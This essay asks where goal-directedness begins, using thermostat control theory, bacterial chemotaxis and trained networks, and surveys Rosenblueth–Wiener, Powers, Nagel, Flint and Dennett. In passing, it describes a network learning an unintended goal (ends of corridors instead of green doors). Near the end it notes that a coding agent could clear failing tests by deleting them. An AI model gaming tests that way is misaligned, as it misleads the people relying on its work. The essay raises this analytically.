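# Where goal-directedness begins, and why it matters for AI alignment

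## Three test cases: a thermostat, a bacterium and a trained network

A system is goal-directed if it behaves so as to bring about a particular outcome. A person walking to a shop for milk is a clear example. There is no such agreement beyond people and the more familiar animals, and engineers, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers give quite different accounts of what a system needs in order to have goals. Here, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. A reactive system gives a fixed response to its present input, regardless of what that response brings about. A doorbell is an uncontroversial example of a reactive system.

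People argue about whether thermostats, bacteria and trained neural networks are goal-directed. A thermostat holds a room at a temperature, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food, and a trained network wins games or completes tasks on a computer. In each case an observer can point to an outcome that the system reliably brings about, and a sceptic can reply that its parts merely respond to whatever acts on them.

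AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers ask about goals because developers train these systems instead of programming their aims, so a system may come to pursue a goal that nobody chose. If it does, its behaviour in untested situations will depend on that goal.

### The thermostat

The simplest household thermostat is a switch. Someone sets the dial to a target temperature, called the setpoint, such as 20 degrees. When the room falls slightly below the setpoint, the switch turns the heater on at full power, and when the room rises slightly above it, the switch turns the heater off. This is negative feedback, in which the gap between the actual and target states drives a correction that shrinks the gap. The heater and the temperature affect each other in a causal loop. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, begins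 with a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC, which kept its water at a constant level much as a toilet tank does. It also covers the 1943 paper in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purpose in terms of feedback.

With an on-off thermostat, the room's temperature drifts up and down around the setpoint for as long as the device runs. A course text from Lund University compares this kind of control to driving with a pedal that has only two positions, no gas and full gas. A proportional controller fixes this by making the correction smaller as the error gets smaller.

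Proportional control has a flaw of its own, and a little arithmetic shows it. Suppose the temperature outside is 0 degrees and the room, at temperature T, loses 0.1(T − 0) degrees an hour through its walls. The heater adds 0.9(20 − T) degrees an hour. The temperature stops changing when gain equals loss:

0.9(20 − T) = 0.1(T − 0), which gives T = 18.

So the room settles at 18 degrees with the dial at 20, because at 18 the heater adds 1.8 degrees an hour and the room loses 1.8 through the walls. This controller produces heat only in response to an error, so on a cold day the heater keeps running only if the room stays below 20. The size of the error depends on the weather, so the room settles at 17 when it is −10 outside and at 19 when it is +10.

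A stronger response narrows the gap but never quite closes it. Replacing 0.9 with 9.9, for example, brings the room to 19.8. In most real systems, a strong response also brings the oscillations back. In a standard example from *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), raising the gain (the multiplier on the error) from 1 to 5 cuts the remaining error from 50 to 17 per cent, but a gain of 8 makes the system unstable.

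A record of past error closes the gap. Let S be the error added up over time, so that an hour spent at 18 degrees adds 2 to S, and let the heater supply 0.9(20 − T) + 0.25S. When the room is too cold, S grows and the heater works harder, and when the room is too warm, S shrinks. The system can therefore settle only at 20. At that temperature the proportional term is zero and S has reached 8, which supplies the 2 degrees an hour lost through the walls. A room that starts at 18 with S at zero gets to within a tenth of a degree of the setpoint in about ten hours. If the outside temperature then drops to −10, S climbs to 12 and the room returns to 20, even though the controller has no information about the weather or the walls.

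Engineers call this integral control. Åström and Murray give the general argument. A constant nonzero error would make the accumulated term grow for ever, so the system would not have settled. Hence if the system settles, it settles with no error, provided the heater is powerful enough. The method is widely used in industry. Åström and Murray quote a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, 97 per cent of which came from the family that combines proportional and integral terms with one for the error's rate of change.

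The accumulated term is also a simple memory. If two rooms are at the same temperature now but one has been cold all morning, an integral thermostat will heat them differently. By the definition above, a proportional thermostat is therefore a reactive system and an integral one is not, although both use negative feedback.

### The bacterium

Chemotaxis is the movement of a cell up or down a chemical gradient. *E. coli* does this although it cannot steer. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes a cell about a thousandth of a millimetre across that swims by rotating a handful of thin helical filaments, the flagella. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a run, which lasts about a second on average. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then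 runs again in a more or less random direction.

In a gradient of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, runs that happen to carry the cell towards higher concentrations last longer, while runs the other way keep roughly their usual length. This difference alone is enough to make the cell drift up the gradient. Berg simulated 100 cells for ten minutes each and found that they drifted at 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8 per cent of their swimming speed.

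The cell is too small and moves too fast to compare the concentration at its front with that at its back, so it compares the current concentration with that of the recent past. Brown and Berg showed this in 1974 by using an enzyme to produce attractant evenly throughout the liquid. The concentration rose over time without forming a gradient, and the cells' runs got longer in every direction.

Later experiments measured how far back in time the cell's comparison reaches. The experimenters fixed a cell to glass by the stub of one flagellum, so its motor spun the whole body, and gave it a very brief pulse of attractant. Counterclockwise rotation became more likely for about a second, then less likely than usual for about three seconds, and the two effects were equal in size. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) concludes from such responses that the cell gives positive weight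 to the last second and negative weight to the three seconds before it, and responds to the difference. A longer memory would help little, because random jostling by water molecules turns the cell off course within about ten seconds.

The chemistry behind this is unusually well understood, and *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues, 2025) gives a current account. Receptor proteins span the cell's membrane and, on the inside, control an enzyme, CheA, which passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. CheY carrying a phosphate binds to the flagellar motor and switches it to clockwise rotation, which causes a tumble. When attractant binds to a receptor on the outside, it inhibits CheA, so less CheY carries phosphate and the run continues. Another protein, CheZ, constantly removes phosphate from CheY, which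 keeps the signal at the motor up to date.

The memory comes from a slower process, methylation, in which the enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors and the enzyme CheB removes them. The tags make receptors more active. When attractant arrives, receptor activity drops at once. Over the following seconds, methylation builds up and returns the activity to its previous level, even if the attractant stays. Because the tags lag behind changes in concentration, their number reflects the concentration a few seconds earlier.

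Biologists call the return to the old level adaptation, and in *E. coli* it is remarkably exact. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, offered an explanation. Suppose that CheR works at a constant maximum rate and that CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In their simplest version, with M for the amount of methylation and A for receptor activity,

rate of change of M = V₁ − V₂ · A/(K + A),

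where V₁ and V₂ are the maximum speeds of the two enzymes and K is a constant that describes how readily CheB binds. Methylation stops changing at only one level of activity, A = K·V₁/(V₂ − V₁), and the concentration of attractant does not occur in that formula. Below this level methylation rises and pushes the activity up, and above it the reverse happens. Nor does the result depend on finely tuned chemistry. When Barkai and Leibler randomly changed every parameter of their fuller model by a factor of two, more than 80 per cent of the altered versions still adapted to within 15 per cent of perfection.

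M adds up past departures of A from a reference level, just as the thermostat's accumulated term, S, adds up past departures from 20 degrees. The cell passes the error through a curve instead of a straight line, but this doesn't change where it settles. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that integral control is built into the structure of the Barkai–Leibler model. They also argued that any robust mechanism for perfect adaptation must contain it in some form. So anyone who thinks that *E. coli* has goals and a thermostat with such a term has none must base the distinction on more than feedback structure.

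The match is also imperfect, because the cell's loop holds the activity of its receptors steady, and nothing in the network stores a target concentration of food. The attractant is a disturbance that the loop cancels, as the weather is for the thermostat. The cell can climb the gradient only because the cancelling is slow. For a few seconds after a change, the activity is off its reference level, and the motor responds to that. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* makes the same point in engineering terms, describing the integral loop as a device for computing rates of change.

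The bacterium can even evolve to climb gradients without the loop. Kargeti and colleagues deleted the gene for CheR, which the loop needs, and then selected the bacteria for spreading through soft agar over 30 rounds of growth. The evolved strains spread about half as far as the normal strain. They also drifted up gradients in open liquid, using a weaker mechanism that does not rely on short-term adaptation.

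### The trained network

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat's policy is a line of arithmetic, while in modern AI the policy is usually a neural network. The network takes a list of input numbers, such as the pixels of a screen or an encoded text, and turns it into a probability for each available action through long chains of multiplication and addition. The multipliers are the network's weights, and a large network has billions of them. They start out random, so the policy is useless at first, and training then changes them.

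In training by imitation, developers collect records of what someone did in a given situation, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the recorded action more probable. Language models begin this way, by learning to predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a score, which may come from the rules of a game, a program that checks answers or human ratings. In one basic version the update is

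change in weights = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the chosen action more probable.

Suppose a policy has a single weight, set so that it goes left or right with equal probability. It goes left and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the standard update formula raises the probability of going left from 50 to about 62 per cent. A reward of zero would leave the probability unchanged. Training uses the reward to adjust the weight, but the network need never receive the reward as an input. Once training ends, the weight is frozen, and the policy keeps acting even when no reward arrives.

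Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee (2026), in *Autotaxis of a Run-and-Tumble Agent via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a simple bacterium-like learner that moves along a line and secretes attractant as it goes. It learns with a table of four numbers rather than a network. Each number tracks the penalty for one action (keep going or reverse) in one state (attractant above or below average), and when the swimmer consults the table, it mostly picks the action with the lower penalty. Keeping going carries no penalty. Reversing carries a larger one when the concentration has been rising over the past few seconds. The swimmer gathered near the attractant peak faster, and in the end more reliably, than a simulated bacterium that did not learn, although no penalty refers to the peak. This result supports only limited conclusions, because the researchers based the penalties on the measured response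 of real *E. coli*, so a good part of the gradient-climbing was there from the start. Unlike a frozen policy, the table also keeps changing as the swimmer moves.

One can read what the swimmer has learned from its table of four numbers, but nobody can do that from a list of a billion weights. Developers don't write the weights themselves. They write the scoring rule or choose the examples, and the algorithm keeps whatever weights do well. Many different settings may do equally well. Suppose developers reward a network for reaching a green door, and in training the green door always stands at the end of a corridor. A policy that heads for green things and a policy that heads for the ends of corridors earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the one the developers intended. The network has no part like the thermostat's dial, which someone set to 20, and researchers would have to investigate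 whether anything inside it does a similar job.

### Three questions

People arguing about these systems often treat three questions as one: whether the system has goals, which goals it has, and whether those goals are its own.

Whether any of the three has goals depends a good deal on how demanding a definition of "goal" we use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory on which an agent acts because its beliefs, desires and intentions cause it to. That theory rules out the thermostat and very probably the bacterium, and many philosophers find it too demanding for simple organisms. Even those who accept it disagree about whether a system must really contain such states or whether it is enough that attributing them to the system predicts what it does.

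Even when everyone agrees that a system has goals, it can be hard to say which ones. The proportional thermostat is set to 20 but settles at 18. Someone who only saw the room at 18 would infer the wrong target, and would need to watch the room through several changes of weather to work out the right one. For *E. coli*, the candidates include reaching food, moving wherever the concentration is rising, and keeping receptor activity at its reference level. The cells in Brown and Berg's evenly mixed liquid lengthened their runs without getting closer to anything, which fits the second goal better than the first. No amount of watching the corridor network in training would show whether its goal is to reach green doors or the ends of corridors.

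Whether a system's goals are its own depends on where they come from and what they are for. The householder picks the thermostat's setpoint, and reaching it neither helps nor harms the thermostat. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, argue that a bacterium is different because it builds and repairs its own control mechanisms, which in turn keep it alive. A trained network is more like the thermostat, since people supplied its scoring rule and it does nothing to maintain its own hardware. But a goal can govern a system's behaviour even if it isn't the system's own. If the network does head for the ends of corridors, it will walk past a green door halfway along.

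## The view that feedback towards an end state is enough

On the least demanding account of goals, a system needs little more than the kind of negative feedback a thermostat has in order to have a goal. On this account, a thermostat has a goal in the same sense as a person walking to a shop, though its goal is far simpler. It does not matter what the system is made of, who built it or whether it has a mind.

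### The 1943 paper

The account came out of a wartime project in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. Wiener and Bigelow then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to apply the idea to machines, animals and people.

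In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. They set aside the object's inner structure and classify its behaviour with four questions.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a running cat | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
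| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed at a final condition? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | Feedback: the same torpedo | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

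The test for purpose excludes some machines that people use for a purpose. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement doesn't lead to a final condition. People aim guns at targets, but nothing in how a gun works tends towards the target, and it fires just as well at random. A target-seeking torpedo passes the test because seeking the target is part of how it works. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful.

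Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a device's output returns as input, as in certain amplifiers. The narrow sense, which is the one that matters here, is negative feedback, as in a thermostat. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but has no feedback in the narrow sense, since it is over before a signal from the eye could correct it. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to conflict with the snake example. Presumably they mean that the snake has to see the frog at some point, even if only before it strikes.

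They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by its own error. Teleology, or explanation by ends, was distrusted because it seemed to put the cause after the effect, as if buying milk at noon could cause someone to leave the house at eleven. Defining it as control by error removes this problem and makes it compatible with determinism. The heater comes on because the room is two degrees too cold now, and the room's later warmth plays no part in causing this.

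The account also suggests how purposeful behaviour can fail. If a machine that follows a light overshoots badly, it corrects harder, overshoots further the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient tries to bring a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They proposed that the cerebellum controls the feedback in voluntary movement. This was an argument by analogy, but it gave physiologists something they could test, unlike explanations based on final causes.

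### What the loop controls

A thermostat's heater reduces the error because someone wired the loop that way. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that found suitable wiring for itself. His homeostat, which he described in *Design for a Brain* (1952), had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position affected the other three. When a magnet swung beyond set limits, a switch gave its unit new, randomly chosen connections, and this repeated until all four magnets settled near the centre. The machine could return to this end state even after Ashby reversed a connection, so that a correction became a push the wrong way. It lost its balance, then tried new connections until it settled again.

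The American control theorist William Powers thought that psychologists had misunderstood which part of the loop matters. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argues that control systems control what they sense, while their output varies as much as it needs to. For example, the integral thermostat in the previous section keeps the room at 20 degrees by supplying 2 degrees an hour when it is 0 outside and 3 when it is −10. A record of the heater's output alone would therefore track the outside temperature.

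A linear version of Powers's equations makes this exact. Let r be the reference value, p the sensed quantity, d the disturbance and G the gain. The system's output is G(r − p), and the sensed quantity is the output plus the disturbance. Solving the two together gives

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G) and output = G(r − d)/(1 + G).

When r is 20 and G is 99, raising the disturbance from 0 to 10 moves the sensed quantity only from 19.8 to 19.9, because the output falls from 19.8 to 9.9 and offsets nearly all of the increase in the disturbance.

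Powers identifies the reference value with the system's purpose. Engineers draw it as an "input" because a machine's user sets it, and Powers complains that psychologists reading Wiener's diagrams mistook it for a stimulus. In an organism, internal processes set the reference value, and an observer can find it only indirectly. Powers describes a common experiment in which a person has to keep a cursor on a mark. The person could just as well keep the cursor a fixed distance to one side. The experimenter would then see a constant error where the person saw none, and could correct it only by stopping the experiment and persuading the person to aim elsewhere.

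If this view is right, a system's goal may differ from the outcome that matters to everyone else. A candle next to a thermostat's sensor will keep the heater off while the room goes cold, because the thermostat holds steady the temperature at its sensor. More strangely, if *E. coli*'s goal is the receptor activity that its methylation loop holds steady, then swimming towards food works against that goal.

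### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers including Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel avoided this difficulty by defining goal-directedness in terms of where a system ends up across many circumstances. They relied on two properties. A system shows persistence if it returns to its course towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity if it can reach the goal from different starting points and by different routes. *E. coli* has both properties, whatever its receptors are doing.

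Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts Nagel's standard example, in which the human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent. It does this whether the person has drunk too much or too little, and by various internal adjustments. Biologists and philosophers still use the two properties. *Mind Everywhere*, a framework for describing goals in cells and tissues, requires only these two for the lowest forms of intelligence. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, builds a definition on Braithwaite's concept of plasticity.

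But a marble in a bowl also has both properties. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone flicks it. A pendulum slowed by friction has them too. Nagel did not want to count such things as goal-directed, so he adopted a further condition from Sommerhoff called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, whatever drives the system off course and whatever brings it back must be independent, meaning that the laws of physics would allow any combination of the two. Physics would allow a kidney to respond in any way to a given level of water in the blood, so a special mechanism has to match the response to the level. A pendulum needs no such mechanism, because its displacement determines how hard gravity pulls it back.

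The condition is hard to apply by watching. The proportional thermostat adds 0.9(20 − T) degrees an hour, so while it works, the temperature fixes the correction just as displacement does for the pendulum. When it is 0 outside, the room's temperature changes by

0.9(20 − T) − 0.1T = 18 − T degrees an hour.

On a day when it is 18 degrees outside, the temperature of an unheated room with the same walls changes by 0.1(18 − T). Both rooms approach 18 degrees along a curve of the same shape, the heated one ten times as fast, yet hardly anyone would say that the unheated room has a goal. But if it gets 10 degrees colder outside, the unheated room ends up 10 degrees colder and the heated one only 1 degree colder. So persistence and plasticity are informative only once we say which disturbances a system withstands, and how well.

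The biologist Ernst Mayr rejected the attempt to explain goal-directedness by feedback. In his view, feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise. An evolved program, chiefly in the DNA, makes the process goal-directed by starting it and encoding its end. Nagel replied that the knee reflex follows a program but has no goal, and that nobody can see the program when judging whether an animal is pursuing something. Okasha accepts that we usually judge by watching behaviour, but points out that how we recognise goal-directedness doesn't settle what it is.

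### Missing goals

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the 1943 paper almost line by line in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He notes that a static object surrounded by moving ones would count as "behaving", because its position relative to them changes. This is easy to fix, since such an object supplies no energy and can be excluded as passive. It is harder to answer his complaint that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The definition requires only that one may interpret the behaviour as directed at a final condition, and with enough ingenuity one can interpret almost anything that way.

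In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener grumbled that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. Their best reply was an example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls were driving it instead of a person. It makes very little difference to the man, who can find out the car's goal by dodging to the left and seeing whether it follows, without asking about anyone's intentions. Taylor was not satisfied, and explained purpose through desires and beliefs, in a broad sense of both words. On his account, the driver has a purpose and the self-steering car probably has none, even if they follow the same path.

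Israel Scheffler found a more damaging case in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole, plainly waiting for a mouse. The 1943 definition describes a goal as a relation to another object, and feedback as signals from the goal, but here there is no mouse for the cat to be related to or to receive signals from. The same problem arises when people look for lost keys that someone has thrown away.

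There are two obvious ways out. One is to define the cat's goal by what it would do, such as catch a mouse if one appeared. But the cat would also pounce on a vole or a toy on a string, so this does not tell us that it is waiting for a mouse. The other is to follow Powers and put the goal inside the system. A thermostat with a broken heater still has its dial set to 20 degrees, even though the room never reaches that temperature. I think this is the better answer, but it requires the cat to have an inner state that concerns mice when no mouse is there. Such a state is close to what philosophers call a representation (an internal state that stands for something else and can be wrong about it), so feedback alone no longer fully explains the cat's goal.

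Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observes that the critics criticised the paper's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides took the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. This is a problem because one could draw a loop for the marble too, with its displacement producing a force and the force reducing the displacement. To explain why the thermostat has feedback and the marble has none, we would want to mention a sensor and a signal carried by a separate part. Those are facts about inner structure, which the 1943 method leaves out.

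### Does the view admit too much?

Other physical systems raise the same problem as the marble. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* mentions that classical mechanics can be written in teleological language by using extremal principles, which describe a path as the one that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible. If fitting such a description were enough for having a goal, every planet would have a goal. Defenders of the view can either accept some of these cases or find a principled way to rank them, and recent work has tried both.

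Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea accept them. Their field theory says that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that guides it. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they use the example of the dung beetle, which hurries away from the dung pile with its ball before other beetles can steal it. The beetle uses the polarised light of the sky to keep a straight course over stones and through grass. Beetles wearing a tiny shield that blocks their view of the sky cannot find their way from the pile. The theory also helps a little with missing goals, because the beetle is guided by the sky and needs no signal from the place it is heading for.

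A rock falling down a well moves within a gravitational field, so Babcock and McShea count it as minimally goal-directed. They don't count it as an agent, because they think an agent must contain both the guiding field and the thing guided. They compare a swimmer dragged out to sea by a current with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both move away from the shore, but only the second swimmer's wants direct the movement. The rock controls no part of itself, whereas *E. coli* has some agency because it has a layered internal structure and controls its own flagella.

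I find the field part of this view more convincing for some cases than for others. The beetle can use the sky to detect which way it is pointing, but it could use the same sky to walk in any direction. Likewise, the air in a room carries information about its temperature, but nothing in the air makes 20 degrees the target. A field can explain how a system detects that it is off course without explaining why it keeps to that course. Babcock and McShea also say that the theory does not predict whether a given thing will be goal-directed in a given field, because that depends on the thing's internal mechanisms.

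Alex Flint, who works on AI alignment, prefers to rank the cases. His essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The definition applies to the whole physical system, so the heater and the room count as one system.

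One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It keeps a current estimate x, computes the slope 4x(x² − 2) of an error function, and subtracts a thousandth of that slope, over and over. Starting from 1, it moves to 1.004 and eventually reaches 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 mid-run, the next step takes it to 2.916 and it heads back to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Some values do prevent this program from recovering, although Flint says it recovers from any number the computer can store. From −1 it settles on −1.41421, and from 30 it overshoots further at every step, like the machine chasing the light. The definition still holds, but the basin, the set of values from which the program recovers, is smaller than Flint says, and one has to find its edges by trying.

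Several familiar objects fail the definition. Billiard balls come to rest somewhere else if someone moves one mid-play. A satellite stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap keeps water in, but a drop that gets out does not tend to return. The ball in a valley meets the definition, and Flint calls it a weak optimising system. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it.

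He also asks how easily we can give a system a different target, a property he calls retargetability. Changing a few memory registers could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but changing where the ball rolls on its own would require reshaping the valley. A tree is in between, since giving it different leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once. Retargetability seems to me a more useful version of what Nagel wanted from orthogonality, because we can check that a thermostat has a dial and a marble doesn't without deciding which physical variables are independent.

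Flint's definition has its own problems. It excludes a program that solves the same equation algebraically in one step, because that program has no path to disturb, even though it gives the same answer. Flint also classes the tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent, without saying exactly what separates the two. Dovetail, a research group that has continued this work, says that agents are "trying" to bring about changes and a ball rolling into a valley is not. That is surely true, but it leaves the difference unexplained.

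### Thermostats and language models

The psychologist Michael Tomasello treats feedback as the basis of agency in animals. *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) argues that evolution cannot prepare an organism for everything it might meet, so some organisms work as feedback control systems. They pursue goals, decide how to reach them in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. A second paper, *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), suggests that AI developers could learn from the increasingly complex agents on the evolutionary line to humans.

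According to You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, a summary of Tomasello's argument, he regards the thermostat as a simple goal-directed agent because it has a target, senses the room and acts to close the gap. By the same account, a language model is merely stimulus-driven, since it answers a prompt and keeps no goal that it checks against the world. Another entry on the site, *Michael Tomasello*, classes the thermostat as stimulus-driven too. The first account of his view is more plausible, because his earlier book also uses the thermostat as its model for feedback control, according to emptywheel's *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (2023).

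On the feedback view, the argument is reasonable for a language model that answers one question and stops. The model takes in its own earlier words as it writes, but this is feedback only in the broad sense that Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside, in which output returns as input. Feedback in that sense need not involve a target or an error measured from it.

Many language models no longer run this way. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, from July 2026, describes them as working in continuous loops with memory and tools. A coding agent, for example, edits a program, runs the tests, reads which ones failed and edits again until they all pass. The failures are an error signal that drives the correction. If someone undoes one of the agent's changes halfway through, the next test run will show a failure and the agent will probably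 repair it, which shows persistence. It also has plasticity, because it can usually fix the program in more than one way. According to the summary of Tomasello's argument, he allows that AI systems able to perceive and act in virtual environments might qualify. If so, he would count a model as goal-directed when it runs in a loop like the coding agent's, as he does a thermostat, but not when the same model runs without one.

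One can accept this and still deny that the goal belongs to the agent. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) holds that AI agents do act for purposes, but that these purposes come from outside them. Hans Jonas had made a similar objection to cybernetics, that it confused serving a purpose with having one. Powers's point matters more for predicting what the agent will do. The coding agent senses test results, and it can bring the number of failures to zero either by repairing the program or by deleting the tests.

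## The view that a system has goals when goals best predict it

Scheffler's cat waits at a mousehole with no mouse in it, and feedback alone does not explain what it is waiting for. *True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), offers a way around this problem. If we assume that the cat wants a mouse and believes there is one in the hole, we can predict, without knowing anything about its brain, that it will stay where it is, pounce if something small comes out, and lose interest once it finds the hole empty. On this view, a system has goals if treating it as having goals reliably predicts what it does.

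### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. This lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction will fail if the clock malfunctions. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to observe, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

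A chess computer shows why attributing goals to a system is useful. Hardly anyone could predict the computer's next move from its circuits. But a typical position has dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, so someone who assumes that the computer wants to win can rule out most moves at once.

The strategy also works in some odd cases. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best, and this was good enough for protecting a water pump. Dennett requires more than a successful prediction, however, because otherwise even a lectern would qualify. We could predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this story adds no predictive power. Everyone already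 knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he had picked its beliefs and desires to fit.

The thermostat does slightly better, but Dennett still puts it at the very bottom of the scale, as a "degenerate" case. Crediting it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, is too generous, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Someone could connect the same mechanism to different parts to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. All it believes is that something is too much one way or the other, and that belief is about the temperature of this room only because of how the thermostat is wired.

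Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also looks for the cheapest fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and its states become more definitely about heat and this house. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world, and he places human beings much further along the same scale.

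### Three beliefs and a goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy had already ascribed only three beliefs to a thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also ascribed to it one goal, that the room should be OK, but no belief about whether the heat is on.

According to McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He also lists conditions for a good set of ascriptions. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, and new ones should come from observation or follow from old ones. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Finally, we should ascribe only as many beliefs as we need to account for the behaviour, so we should ascribe none to a stone.

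McCarthy admits that the benefit is modest for a single thermostat, whose workings anyone can learn. It is larger for thermostats in general, because they measure temperature in different ways but can all be described with the same three beliefs. Ascribing beliefs also helps with repairs. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither was mistaken. A stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water.

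The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, regards all such talk as metaphor. He argues that we say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because our tools are extensions of our own purposes, and that we learn nothing about the thermostat by saying so. His main argument is a thought experiment in which he sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers look like a native speaker's to people outside, yet he understands no Chinese. If he is right, predicting a system perfectly from the outside would not show that it understands anything.

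McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that ascribing beliefs to thermostats doesn't mean ascribing them to every light switch and telephone. It makes sense where it is the best way to express what someone knows. For example, we can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child can then make the right prediction without a lesson in electrical engineering. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need them if sets never had more than one member, but they belong in any sensible number system. In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) explained that he had picked the thermostat because we can understand it without the concept of belief.

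The candle example does not refute Searle, since a metaphor can also lead to a correct prediction. But his argument doesn't make the prediction less reliable, because we can predict when the furnace will shut off without settling whether the thermostat literally thinks anything.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter test, under which a system has a goal only if the goal unites cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that the animal seeks food does. A simple thermostat has no goal by this test, because one mechanism explains every occasion on which it turns on the heat.

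### The Martians and the stockbroker

Searle objects that goals ascribed in this way aren't literally there. A related worry is that a system might have goals for some observers but not for others. Robert Nozick raised this with Dennett by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict human behaviour particle by particle. They would not need to ascribe beliefs and desires to us, just as a good engineer doesn't need to ascribe them to a thermostat. It seems to follow that whether we have beliefs and desires depends on how intelligent the observer is.

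Dennett answers that these Martians would miss a real pattern in the world. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They could still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

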